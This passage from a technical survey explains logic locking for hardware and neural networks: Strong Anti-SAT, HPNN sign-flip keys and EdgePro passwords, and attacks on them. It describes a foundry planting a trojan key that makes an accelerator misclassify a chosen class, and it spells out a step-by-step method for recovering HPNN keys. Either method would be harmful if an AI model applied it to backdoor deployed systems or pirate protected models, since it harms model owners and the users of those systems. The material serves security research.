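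Both versions add little overhead. Liu and colleagues counted gates and found that Strong Anti-SAT with two blocks and four critical inputs enlarged a 32-bit multiplier by 4.35%, compared with 7.87% for SFLL and 7.93% for Anti-SAT combined with ordinary key gates. But when Liu later had design software lay out the circuits for a 90-nanometre process, Strong Anti-SAT took on average 2.22% more area than SFLL, and the robust version 1.49% more. Power and delay differed from SFLL's by less than 1%.

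### Choosing the critical inputs

For the general-purpose programs, Liu chose critical inputs arbitrarily from those that all the programs used. For neural networks, Liu looked at the weights, which make up a large part of a multiplier's inputs. Weights follow a similar distribution in most networks, with many values close to zero. Liu took one value at a time, corrupted only the multiplications that involved it and measured how much accuracy the network lost. The values whose corruption reduces accuracy the most are the natural candidates for critical inputs. Liu illustrated the method with LeNet, a small classifier for digits, and CaffeNet, the largest of the five networks.

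Liu then ran the benchmarks with one, two, four and eight critical inputs. Strong Anti-SAT now seriously reduced the networks' accuracy, but so did SFLL when it protected the same inputs. With four critical inputs, Strong Anti-SAT also took only a roughly constant multiple of SFLL's queries as the key grew longer. Most of the improvement over the first experiment therefore seems to come from choosing the inputs carefully rather than from the new circuit.

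The choice also helps the attacker. The formula $(2^n + m)/2$ assumes that the solver picks inputs at random, but an attacker has no reason to do so. In the three-bit example, queries on 000 and 100 eliminate every wrong key. With one block, $m$ queries on the critical inputs always do this, even if $n$ is 32 and the formula gives about two billion. An attacker doesn't know the critical inputs in advance, but does know that they matter to ordinary networks. The weights of a few popular models would probably include them all. LeNet-sized models have well under a million weights and CaffeNet has tens of millions, so trying them all would take far fewer than two billion queries.

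A multiplier is an odd thing to lock, because everyone knows what it should output. An attacker who has recognised it in the netlist doesn't need an unlocked chip as an oracle, since any computer can calculate the right products. This also weakens the robust version, because the altered multiplier gives wrong products on exactly the critical inputs, and an attacker can find these without the key by testing common weights. A foundry willing to redraw part of the layout can also replace the whole unit with its own multiplier.

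The critical inputs should also be critical for many models that the designer did not foresee, provided they use the same number format. Liu's evidence comes from only five image classifiers, but their weights have similar distributions, and that shape is common in other networks. The idea may not carry over as easily to a different format. If a chip stores weights as 8-bit integers, each layer usually has its own scale, so the same bit pattern can stand for 0.01 in one layer and 0.3 in the next. The designer would then have to choose bit patterns that matter across all these scales.

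Narrow formats also limit how many queries the lock can withstand. A multiplier for two 8-bit numbers has 16 input bits and only 65,536 possible inputs, so an attacker can try them all. By the formula, a single block on such a multiplier lasts about 32,770 queries. The designer would have to lock something wider, such as the adder that accumulates the products.

A pirate can also adapt the model to a chosen wrong key. The pirate can work out from the netlist which inputs that key spoils, then replace any weight that triggers an error with the nearest value that doesn't, which would rarely matter to the network. If the network uses ReLU, the pirate can instead double all the weights and biases in one layer and halve the weights in the next. This leaves the network's answers unchanged but gives the multipliers different numbers. Xie's attack, which used an error profile and tuned weights, also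 adapted the model in this general way, before Liu's version of the lock existed. These methods help a pirate who supplies the model or the software that loads it, but are less useful to one who sells bare chips to unsuspecting customers.

Zuzak, another member of the group, considered the design of the whole chip. *Designing Effective Logic Obfuscation* presents his algorithms for choosing which of a program's operations run on the locked units, so that the errors from a wrong key have more effect. This lets the designer adjust more than the choice of inputs, but it also makes the lock more dependent on the programs the designer had in mind.

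### Wrong keys as backdoors

In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider a foundry that deliberately picks a wrong key. It makes extra accelerators, loads them with a key under which they work well except on one kind of input, and sells them through unofficial channels. The attackers could later exploit the fault, for example to get past a face recognition system or make a self-driving car misread a traffic sign. Xu and colleagues call such a key a trojan key.

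The name comes from neural trojans, which are backdoors that an attacker trains into a model. For example, a face recogniser might work normally except that it identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. The foundry can't retrain the model, because the customer may load it long after the chip has left the factory. It can only choose the key, so it has to rely on features that the model's neurons already respond to. The trigger is therefore a whole class of inputs, such as all pictures of cars.

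Finding the key by trial and error would take far too long. Xu and colleagues instead treat it as one more weight of the network. In their experiments the lock acts on the output of a neuron:

$$x = g\Big(f\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + b\Big);\, k\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the activation function, $k$ is the key and $g$ describes the lock. With the correct key, $g$ changes nothing, but a wrong key makes it add a large error to a narrow range of values whose position depends on the key. The attacker works out $g$ from the netlist, gives the examples of the trigger class false labels and trains the network in the usual way, with all the real weights frozen so that only $k$ can change. Training moves the faulty range to values that the neuron produces mainly for the trigger class.

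The foundry doesn't have to know the weights. According to Xu and colleagues, it can observe each neuron's inputs and outputs through the scan chain of a legally bought chip and compute the training steps from those. It needs some examples of the trigger class, but not the original training data.

Xu and colleagues simulated three accelerators and locked one randomly chosen neuron in each. One accelerator ran a small network on handwritten digits. The other two ran deeper image networks, ResNet18 and ResNeXt29, on CIFAR10. Xu and colleagues attacked class 1 and class 6 in turn, which are cars and frogs in CIFAR10. The table shows the change in accuracy on the attacked class, in percentage points.

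| Network | Class 1 | Class 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit network | −37.4 | −41.9 |
| ResNet18 | −50.6 | −65.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | −69.5 | −78.6 |

For ResNeXt29, accuracy fell by an average of 74 points on the chosen class and 1.7 points on the others. The small network showed more side effects. When the attackers aimed at the digit 1, accuracy on the digit 9 fell by 22 points. Real accelerators use the same hardware for many neurons in turn, so Xu and colleagues also let the locked unit compute three and then five neurons of the larger networks. The result for ResNeXt29 stayed the same.

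They had much less success steering the errors. When they tried to make ResNet18 mistake the trigger class for a particular other class, the probability of that mistake rose by only 1.15 percentage points on average. The key controls when the error occurs but not how large it is, so the attacker can't tune it to favour one wrong answer. For now, this rules out the scenario Xu and colleagues use to motivate the attack, in which a door opens because the system takes an intruder for a specific employee. A camera that fails to recognise someone on a watch list is a more realistic worry.

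The attacker also risks detection. With ten equally common classes, the ResNeXt29 figures amount to a fall of about nine points in overall accuracy, and any buyer who checks the classes separately will notice that one of them hardly works. Xu and colleagues concede that the trigger isn't very stealthy. A failing class would be harder to spot among a thousand, because it would barely affect overall accuracy.

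Low-error locks are vulnerable to this attack because most wrong keys leave the chip working well enough to sell, whereas a chip reduced to guessing would be unsellable. Different wrong keys also cause errors on different inputs, so a dishonest foundry can choose the fault by choosing the key. The fault is hard to find by inspection because the silicon matches that of a genuine chip and only the contents of the key memory differ. Without the lock, the foundry would have to alter the circuit to plant such a backdoor.

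The danger probably varies within this family of locks. Xu and colleagues simulated a lock that corrupts a range of neighbouring values, and a neuron's output may often fall in that range. A strict point-function lock on a wide number corrupts a single value, which the neuron might never produce. Strong Anti-SAT seems more vulnerable, because its designer places the errors on values that networks use often. But when there are few critical inputs, the attacker also has fewer places to put the fault.

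### Binary networks and majority logic

Designers can avoid the problem of rare errors by locking a network whose arithmetic doesn't allow them. A binary neural network stores each weight, and usually each value passed between layers, as +1 or −1. Multiplying two such numbers takes a single XNOR gate. Each neuron counts the positive products and outputs +1 if there are enough of them.

A multiplier with two input bits has only four possible inputs, so any error it makes is frequent. If a wrong key bit inverts its output, every product it computes has the wrong sign. Suppose the correct sum of a neuron's products is $S$, and a wrong key inverts a randomly chosen share $f$ of them. The expected sum is then

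$$(1 - 2f)\,S$$

A random key flips the sign of about half the products, so the expected sum is zero for any input. The neuron's output then contains almost no information about the picture, and after a few such layers the network's predictions are no better than chance.

Alireza Mohseni, Mohammad Hossein Moaiyeri and Mohammad Javad Adel published a majority-logic lock for binary networks in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. A majority gate outputs the value that most of its inputs share. A three-input gate acts as an AND gate if one input is fixed at 0 and as an OR gate if that input is fixed at 1, so a single bit can switch its function. Majority logic also suits binary networks because each neuron in effect takes a majority vote among its products. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* lists this lock among those that keep accuracy close to random guessing without the correct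 key.

A lock that causes frequent errors when the key is wrong has the same weakness as the earliest circuit locks. An attacker who can read the inputs and output of one XNOR gate on an unlocked chip can tell from a single observation whether its key bit inverts the product. With full access to the scan chain, they could work out many key bits from the same query. This kind of lock therefore depends on preventing attackers from reading any of the chip's signals except the output of the last layer.

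## Flipping the signs of neurons with a key

One wrong product has little effect on a sum of hundreds, but a lock can change the finished sum instead. The Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), which Chakraborty and colleagues presented at the 2020 Design Automation Conference, reverses the sign of the sum in selected neurons just before the activation function. The owner trains the network with a secret key in place and shares it on a public platform. Anyone can download the network, but it works properly only on a chip that contains the key.

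### One sign per neuron

Li and colleagues, who later attacked this lock, write the pre-activation value of a locked neuron as

$$z = (-1)^K (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where $K$ is the neuron's key bit. If $K$ is 0, the sum keeps its sign, and if $K$ is 1, the sum is negated. As in the earlier example, a wrong bit turns a sum of 2 into −2, so the neuron outputs 0 instead of 2. If the right sum is −2, the neuron outputs 2 instead of 0. A wrong bit therefore makes the neuron output zero whenever it should output something, and something whenever it should output zero.

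HPNN locks a small subset of the neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the final scores. The weights have to fit the key, because if sign flips were simply added to a trained network, the right key would be all zeros, as in a circuit whose designer had only inserted XOR gates.

### Training around the key

Training shows the network an example and measures its error, called the loss. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradients, starting from the last layer. In HPNN the key stays fixed throughout. If $L$ is the loss and $a$ is the output of a locked neuron, the chain rule gives

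$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}'(z) \cdot (-1)^K \cdot x_j$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}'(z)$ is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. A key bit of 1 reverses the direction in which the neuron's weights move. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) calls this key-dependent backpropagation and stresses that it ties the learned weights to the secret key.

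A neuron with inputs 3 and 4, weights −2 and 1, no bias and a key bit of 1 has a sum of −2, which the lock turns into 2. If the loss falls by 1 for each unit increase in the output, the gradients for the weights are 3 and 4. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become −2.3 and 0.6. The new sum is −4.5, so the neuron outputs 4.5. An unlocked neuron that starts with weights 2 and −1 would move to 2.3 and −0.6 and also output 4.5.

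The weights of the two neurons stay equal in size and opposite in sign at every later step. Training a locked network is therefore the same as training an ordinary one whose starting weights have the opposite sign in every neuron whose key bit is 1. Starting weights are usually random and as likely to be positive as negative, so flipping their signs makes no difference on average. The owner could also train an ordinary network first, then pick a key and negate the weights and bias of every neuron whose bit is 1. The published file would look no different to a pirate.

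This matters because Li and colleagues say HPNN's key bits are entangled with the trained parameters, which they count as an advantage over schemes that scramble a model's inputs or outputs. A few minutes of sign changes after training would entangle them just as well. Flipping signs afterwards is also more convenient. *RBNN* (2021), which proposes a competing lock for binary networks, points out that HPNN's owner must know the key during training. An owner who flips signs afterwards can replace a leaked key without retraining, or give each customer a differently locked copy.

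The equivalence has limits. An image network applies the same filter at many positions in a picture. If the key gives different bits to different positions, negating the filter would correct its output at some positions and spoil it at the rest, so the owner has to train with the key in place. The owner also has to do this if a flip acts on a sum that includes values copied from an earlier layer, as in a residual network such as ResNet, because negating the layer's own weights does not negate the copied values.

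### What the pirate lacks

The lock hides very little information. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the published file contains all 1,000 weights and the bias, either all correct or all negated. A pirate who learns the signs can multiply them into the weights to get an ordinary network that needs no special chip. It computes exactly what the licensed copy does, because negating a number twice restores it. HPNN's security therefore depends entirely on how hard the signs are to find.

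The owner should draw the key bits at random. If nearly all of them were 0, a pirate could start from the all-zero key and try changing a few bits at a time. *SNNGX* (2024), which encrypts selected weight bits in spiking networks (networks whose neurons exchange brief pulses), gives a similar example. A layer with 150 weights has $1.42 \times 10^{45}$ combinations of signs, but if the owner has encrypted only five sign bits, a pirate needs at most about $6.13 \times 10^8$ tries, which is feasible. A pirate can also succeed with only part of the key if that part covers the important weights.

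Random key bits protect against guessing, but not against a pirate who can query an unlocked device. Li and colleagues used such queries to recover HPNN's keys.

### The key in the chip

HPNN's key is stored on the accelerator chip. Li and colleagues say it can be held in a tamper-proof memory, a Trusted Platform Module (a small security chip found in many computers) or a Hardware Security Module (a hardened device for storing keys). The accelerator, the storage and the key together act as a licence, and the owner can publicly release later versions of the model for the same licence holders. *RBNN* objects that cheap and mid-range mobile devices are unlikely to have secure storage.

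The flip is simple to build. Chips usually store whole numbers in two's complement, where negating a number means inverting all its binary digits and adding 1. In four digits, 2 is 0010. Inverting gives 1101, and adding 1 gives 1110, which stands for −2. To make this depend on the key, the chip can XOR each digit with the key bit and then add the key bit to the result. This negates the number if the key bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the key bit is 0. The chip needs to do this only once per neuron, however many products go into the sum.

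Delivering the right bit at the right time is harder, because an accelerator computes many neurons one after another in the same unit. The designer can fetch a new bit for each locked neuron, but the whole key must then move through the chip in the correct order. Wiring one bit permanently to each unit would be simpler, but the key would have only as many bits as the chip has units, and a model would work only on chips that assign neurons to units in the same way. Positions that share a filter could also end up on units with different bits, and the owner would then have to train around the key.

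*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* classes HPNN as a "hard" lock, in contrast to "soft" locks, which only make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong device. The distinction is not sharp, because an HPNN file also runs on any computer, and only its bad answers stop a pirate from using it.

### How much accuracy a wrong key costs

Chakraborty and colleagues report that unauthorised use reduced accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset. On a test with ten equally common classes, where guessing scores 10%, a drop of that size would bring a network from between about 83% and 90% accuracy down to guessing. They also report that the lock withstood fine-tuning.

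Wrong keys don't always reduce accuracy this much. The ResNet that Li and colleagues locked lost almost no accuracy under random wrong keys. The damage depends on which neurons the owner locks and on the rest of the network. ResNet copies values past each block of layers, so much of the signal probably bypasses the locked neurons. Language models tolerate sign flips even better, and in *LLA*, Li and colleagues shuffle neurons' outputs instead.

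### Neurons that need a set value

HPNN's key changes only the sign of a neuron's sum. *EdgePro* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces the entire output of selected neurons. It randomly selects 5% of the neurons in each layer as "authorization neurons" and assigns each a fixed "locking value" between 0 and 1. On a licensed device, the software replaces these neurons' outputs with their locking values and multiplies each layer's output by a secret scale factor. The password consists of the authorization neurons' positions, the locking values and the scale factors.

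For neuron $i$ in the next layer, Chen and colleagues give the output as

$$a_i = \gamma \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \notin A} w_{ji}\,a_j + b_i + \sum_{j \in A} v_j\Big)$$

Here $A$ is the set of authorization neurons in the previous layer, $v_j$ are their locking values and $\gamma$ is the scale factor. Suppose the ordinary neurons and the bias contribute 1.2, the one authorization neuron has a locking value of 0.7, and the scale factor is 0.5. With the password, the output is half of 1.9, or 0.95. Without it, the authorization neuron passes on the value it computes. If that value is 3 and its weight is −1, the sum is −1.8 and the output is 0.

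HPNN's training never uses a wrong key, so the loss of accuracy with a wrong key is a side effect. Chen and colleagues train the network to lose accuracy without the password. They split the training data into halves and give every example in one half a wrong label. Each round of training uses a batch with correct labels and the password applied, then a batch with wrong labels and the authorization neurons left to compute freely. The network learns a single set of weights that produces correct answers with the password and incorrect answers without it.

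Chen and colleagues tested twelve image classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of one for each dataset.

| Network and dataset | Classes | Ordinary training | With password | Without password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 10 | 100.00% | 99.29% | 10.01% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.28% | 87.10% | 11.71% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.77% | 70.52% | 1.00% |
| DenseNet-121, Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 55.47% | 55.10% | 0.35% |

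Across all twelve, the password holder loses about 0.76 points on average. The extra running time on an ordinary graphics processor ranges from 18% for ResNet-18 to 113% for VGG-19.

The last column shows the accuracy a thief gets by running the file with no password, not with a wrong one. Training penalizes only the no-password case. A thief who sets some neurons to wrong values puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, and in some of those states the network is still accurate. In one test on LeNet-5, the password was to set neuron 29 of the fourth layer to 0.7. Setting neuron 1 to 0.5 instead gave 97.90% accuracy, compared with 99.18% for the real password.

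This is less surprising because a neuron with a constant output carries no information about the picture and only shifts the sums in the next layer. With the password, the model is therefore an ordinary network with 5% of its neurons missing and different biases. By the formula above, the locking values in a layer shift every sum in the next layer by the same total, so a thief would not have to get each value right.

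EdgePro's password is much longer than an HPNN key for the same number of neurons. VGG-19 has 50,782 neurons by Chen and colleagues' count, so 5% is about 2,540, which HPNN would lock with one bit each. EdgePro needs at least about 14,500 bits to record which neurons it has chosen, plus another 20,300 for their locking values if each is stored in 8 bits. But many of these passwords are interchangeable, and the owner can't choose freely among the rest. Locking values between 8 and 16 cut accuracy by 16.3% compared with values between 0 and 1, and made the authorization neurons easier to spot. Some ranges of scale factors made LeNet-5 impossible to train. Where HPNN's flips are equivalent to negating weights, every key allows the same accuracy, so HPNN has no such restriction.

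### Attacks on EdgePro

Chen and colleagues first searched for the password on LeNet-5 by trying neurons and values in turn, assuming the thief already knew the scale factors. With one authorization neuron, the search took between 16 seconds and 28 minutes. With two, it took over 13 hours when the thief knew which layers to search, and ran out of time otherwise. The password it found had one locking value badly wrong (0.7 instead of 0.2) but still gave 96.25% accuracy. In the journal version of *EdgePro* (2024), they extended the test to three neurons and a 48-hour limit, and concluded that cracking a model with many authorization neurons would take far more resources than training a new one.

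That conclusion holds only for a blind search. A thief with labelled examples could treat the locking values as trainable numbers and use gradients to find them, much as Xu and colleagues did with the trojan key for accelerators.

In another attack, the thief removed the neurons that seemed least important, hoping to delete the authorization neurons among them. Removing 60% of LeNet-5's neurons raised its accuracy without the password from 11.10% to as much as 62.33%, while the larger networks stayed below 23%. Chen and colleagues count this as a successful defence, but the LeNet-5 result is worrying because the thief achieved it without any retraining.

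Chen and colleagues tested retraining separately. With a tenth of the test data, EdgePro resisted retraining better than three rival locks. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, retrained EdgePro models reached only about a quarter of the accuracy of retrained models protected by the rival locks. Ten times as much data raised accuracy by a further 42% on average, but they considered the models still far from usable.

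The more basic problem is that EdgePro runs in software, so the locking values must appear in the device's memory whenever a licensed user runs the model. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can read that memory at any time. The attacker can find these values by feeding in a few different pictures and noting which neurons give the same non-zero output every time. EdgePro therefore needs protected hardware against this attacker as much as HPNN does.

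A thief can also use a licensed device's correct answers as labels for training a copy from scratch. Chen and colleagues found that adding authorization neurons does not prevent this and proposed adding noise to the model's outputs as a separate defence.

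## Recovering the key of a sign-flip lock

In HPNN, each locked neuron has a secret sign. Earlier attempts to find these signs, including a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombined its best keys, achieved low accuracy. The attack that Li and colleagues published in 2024 recovers the signs exactly. The pirate needs no training data, only the published file and an unlocked device that outputs either a score for each class or the probabilities computed from those scores.

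### Why a SAT solver does not help

The solver in the SAT attack handles only true-or-false conditions, but a ReLU network works with real numbers, so its description also needs linear inequalities. The usual way to express $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ uses a switch $d$ that is either 0 or 1, and a constant $M$ larger than any value in the network:

$$a \geq 0, \quad a \geq z, \quad a \leq Md, \quad a \leq z + M(1-d)$$

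These conditions force $a$ to equal $z$ when $d$ is 1 and to equal 0 when $d$ is 0. They are called mixed-integer constraints because some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any real value.

Every neuron adds a switch that the solver has to set, and $n$ switches have $2^n$ settings. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness for Mission-critical Systems with Formal Methods* (Li, 2023), an earlier and longer account of the attack, includes a version of the image network AlexNet with 716,554 neurons. The search for a distinguishing input uses two copies of the network, so the solver has to set about 1.4 million switches, and each answer from the device adds more. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can attack a whole network at once this way.

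A chip computes with binary digits, so a Boolean description of its computation exists in principle. But that description would have to include every multiplication, and SAT solvers are known to be slow at reasoning about multipliers.

### One neuron

The new attack starts from a weakness of the sign flip. Suppose the file lists a locked neuron with one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of −1:

$$z = 2x - 1$$

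The device passes on $z$ if the key bit $K$ is 0 and $-z$ if it is 1. Both are zero at $x = 0.5$, so the attacker can compute this point, called the critical point, without knowing $K$. The key bit determines on which side of the critical point the neuron is active and passes its value on. On the other side, ReLU holds the neuron's output at zero.

Suppose the rest of the network multiplies the neuron's output by 3 and adds 1 to get the score. The attacker queries the device at the critical point and a small step to either side.

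| Input $x$ | $z$ | Score if $K = 0$ | Score if $K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1 |

The key bit is 0 if the score changes on the right and 1 if it changes on the left. The attacker only needs to know whether the score changes, not the 3 or the 1.

With two inputs, the critical points of a neuron in the first layer form a straight line, called its zero line here. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, they form a flat 783-dimensional surface, but the same principle applies. The zero line of a neuron in a later layer bends wherever it crosses the zero line of an earlier neuron, because the earlier neuron switches on or off there. The line's position therefore depends on the key bits of earlier layers, but not on the neuron's own key bit or any other in the same layer.

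This lets the attacker work through the network one layer at a time. Once the key bits for the earlier layers are known, the attacker can find a critical point for any neuron in the current layer using only the file, and needs the device only for the final test. The attacker picks a random straight path through the input space, computes the neuron's sum at points along it, and looks for two neighbouring points where the sum has opposite signs. Halving the gap between them 30 times narrows it by a factor of about a billion.

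### Isolating one neuron among many

In a real layer, a step that changes one neuron's sum usually changes the others too. The score may then change on both sides of the critical point, which makes the test fail. The attacker needs a direction that changes the target neuron's sum but no other sum in its layer.

Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

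A step $(v_1, v_2)$ changes $z_1$ by $v_1 + v_2$ and $z_2$ by $v_1 - v_2$. To raise $z_1$ by 1 without changing $z_2$, the attacker solves $v_1 + v_2 = 1$ and $v_1 - v_2 = 0$, which gives $v = (0.5, 0.5)$. A fifth of this step moves the input from the critical point $(0.7, 0.3)$ to $(0.8, 0.4)$. This raises $z_1$ from 0 to 0.2 and leaves $z_2$ at 0.4, so any change in the score must come from the first neuron.

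For deeper layers the attacker uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. Near a given point, all the layers up to the current one collapse into a single matrix

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = A^{(i)} D^{(i-1)} A^{(i-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} A^{(1)}$$

where each $A$ holds the weights of a layer, with the signs recovered so far, and each $D$ keeps the active neurons and sets the others to zero. The attacker then looks for a step $v$ with

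$$\hat{A}^{(i)} v = e_j$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 for the target neuron and 0 for every other neuron in its layer. Li and colleagues find $v$ by least squares, a standard method that gets as close to solving a set of equations as possible. They keep the step small so that it doesn't cross any other neuron's zero line.

The equations sometimes have no solution. If the example had a third neuron with $z_3 = x_1$, a step that isolates the first neuron would also need $v_1 = 0$, which contradicts $v_1 = 0.5$. Three sums can't be set independently with only two inputs. The same problem occurs wherever a layer is wider than an earlier layer, since all the signals must pass through the narrower one.

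Inactive neurons make this worse because they block signals too. In a randomly initialised network, about half of each layer is inactive for any given input. The small digit classifier in the experiments has 784 inputs followed by layers of 256 and 64 neurons, so even if only 128 neurons in the first layer are active, they are enough to control the 64 in the second. The standard LeNet-5 has fully connected layers of 120 and 84 neurons, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Only about 60 of the 120 are active, too few to control the 84. In Li's tests on LeNet, the step method recovered the bits in the first of the network's two locked layers but failed in the second.

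The equations include more constraints than the attacker needs. An inactive neuron stays inactive during a small step, so its sum can change without affecting the score. HPNN locks only some neurons, and the attacker can tell from the file which of the unlocked ones are inactive. Leaving those neurons out should make more of the equations solvable.

A change can also fail to reach the output if every path from the target neuron runs through inactive neurons. Li and colleagues expect this to be rare because a neuron usually feeds many others. If neither step changes the score, the attacker tries a different critical point.

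### Training the remaining bits and checking them

The attacker uses training to find the key bits that the step method can't reach. Each unknown bit is replaced by a number $K'$ between −1 and 1 that multiplies the neuron's sum. The attacker queries the device with random inputs, then keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the $K'$ values until the file's outputs are close to the device's. A positive $K'$ then gives a key bit of 0, and a negative $K'$ gives a key bit of 1.

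Training can get key bits wrong, and one wrong bit puts the zero lines of later layers in the wrong places, so the attacker checks each layer before moving on. In the one-neuron example, suppose the next neuron subtracts 0.2 from the first one's output. If $K$ is 0, the first neuron outputs 0.2 at $x = 0.6$, so the next neuron's critical point is there. If $K$ is 1, the critical point is at $x = 0.4$. An attacker who thinks $K$ is 0 can query the device at 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61. If the three scores lie on a straight line, nothing switches at 0.6 and the guess is wrong.

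In a real network the attacker does this for every neuron in the next layer and accepts the bits if the device's output bends at most of the predicted places. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a wrong prediction is very unlikely to land on a bend by chance. The last hidden layer has no ReLU layer after it, so for that layer the attacker compares the outputs of the file and the device directly.

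When a layer fails the check, the attacker flips the bits one at a time, starting with those whose $K'$ ended up closest to zero, and repeats the check after each flip. If no single flip works, the attacker tries pairs, then triples, and so on.

### Twelve locks and their keys

Li and colleagues tested the attack on four kinds of network. LeNet and a plain network with two hidden layers classify handwritten digits (MNIST), while an 18-layer ResNet and a 12-block vision transformer classify small photographs (CIFAR-10). They modified the transformer to use ReLU. For each network they tried three key lengths, choosing the neurons and key bits at random.

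| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Bits found by training alone | Time, full attack | Queries, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100.0% | 0.18 s | 156 |
| | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 93.8% | 0.25 s | 252 |
| | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 0.35 s | 444 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 6.48 s | 1,166 |
| | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 96.9% | 7.49 s | 1,262 |
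| | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 10.02 s | 1,464 |
| ResNet | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 256 s | 17,296 |
| | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 347 s | 28,096 |
| | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 1,247 s | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 954 s | 12,864 |
| | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 1,445 s | 18,912 |
| | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 6,705 s | 95,808 |

The full attack recovered every key bit in all twelve cases. The slowest took just under two hours on one workstation. For the plain network, the attack used exactly three queries per key bit plus another 60 in each case. The three queries were at the critical point and a step to either side of it, and the other 60 were presumably used for the checks. On ResNet and the transformer, checking and correcting took most of the time.

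Training alone did much worse on the large networks. It works better as part of the full attack because it deals with only one layer at a time. In Li's experiments on the plain network, LeNet and AlexNet, it got at most three key bits wrong per layer.

The wrong-key column is the strongest evidence against HPNN. Chakraborty and colleagues had reported that accuracy fell by at least 73 points without the key. It fell that far for only three of these twelve locks, the two with the longer keys on the plain network and the one with the longest key on LeNet. A random key lowered accuracy by less than one point on ResNet and the transformer. AlexNet's accuracy was 91.0% under wrong 256-bit keys and 91.7% under the right one.

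The share of neurons that a key affects probably explains much of this. The plain network has 320 hidden neurons, so 128 key bits lock 40% of them, including the whole second layer. AlexNet's 256 key bits lock about 0.04% of its neurons. Li also suggests that AlexNet tolerates wrong keys because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

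How much a wrong key reduces accuracy also depends on which layers contain the key bits. When Li put 64 key bits into LeNet's convolutional layers, which slide filters across the picture, wrong keys reduced accuracy by 4.7%. With 64 bits in the fully connected layers instead, wrong keys reduced it by 49.1%.

The locks on ResNet and the transformer barely worked before the attack, so those results are weak evidence about piracy and matter only to an attacker who needs an exact copy. The attack took about ten seconds or less to break each of the five locks that cut accuracy below 50%, but those locks were on small networks. None of the twelve tests used a large network with a lock that does serious damage. Such a lock would probably need many more key bits, though bits with more effect on the output should be easier to train.

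### What the correctness theorem proves

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm always terminates and returns a correct key. It terminates because it never tries the same setting of a layer's bits twice, and the key is correct because the algorithm accepts only settings that pass the check.

The second step assumes that the check never makes a mistake, but elsewhere the paper describes the check in terms of likelihood. An unrelated zero line can run through the place where the attacker looks, and inactive neurons can hide a real bend. To tolerate such accidents, the check requires a match for only a majority of the neurons. For the last hidden layer, the attacker compares outputs on a finite set of inputs, and two different functions can agree on all of them. The theorem would be more accurate if it guaranteed a correct key only with high probability.

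A mistake might also make the search fail. If the check accepts a wrong bit in one layer, the predicted zero lines in the following layers are wrong whatever bits the attacker tries there. The published algorithm doesn't revise earlier layers, so it would try every setting of the next layer and find none that works. It recovered every bit in all twelve experiments, so such errors seem rare in practice.

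The guarantee that the algorithm terminates is weaker than it sounds. In the worst case the number of checks is

$$\sum_i 2^{|K_i|}$$

where $|K_i|$ is the number of key bits in layer $i$. For the plain network with 64 bits in each of two layers, this comes to about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$. That is a great improvement on the $2^{128}$ settings of the whole key, but still far too many to try.

The amount of work the attack actually takes depends on how many bits training gets wrong. With three wrong bits among 64, the attacker has to check at most 43,744 settings, and usually far fewer because they try flipping the least certain bits first. With ten wrong bits among 128, there are about $2.3 \times 10^{14}$ settings with exactly ten flips alone. There is some sign of this growth in the experiments, where going from 128 to 196 key bits made the attack on ResNet use 4.4 times as many queries and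 the attack on the transformer 5.1 times as many.

### Finding thousands of signs in polynomial time

Work on a harder problem suggests that locking many more neurons in wide layers wouldn't help the owner. Cryptographers have studied how to extract a ReLU network from its outputs, without the weight file. They first recover each neuron's weights and bias up to an unknown factor, then find the sign of that factor. Finding the signs is the same problem as breaking HPNN with every neuron locked.

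In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov could isolate single neurons only in networks whose layers shrank quickly enough, much as in the step method above. For other networks they tried every combination of signs in a layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

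Their main method, the neuron wiggle, doesn't try to hold the other neurons still. The attacker chooses a small step that changes the target neuron's sum as much as possible compared with the others. If $e_k$ is the change in neuron $k$'s sum and $c_k$ is the effect of its output on the score, the score changes by

$$\sum_{k \text{ active}} c_k e_k$$

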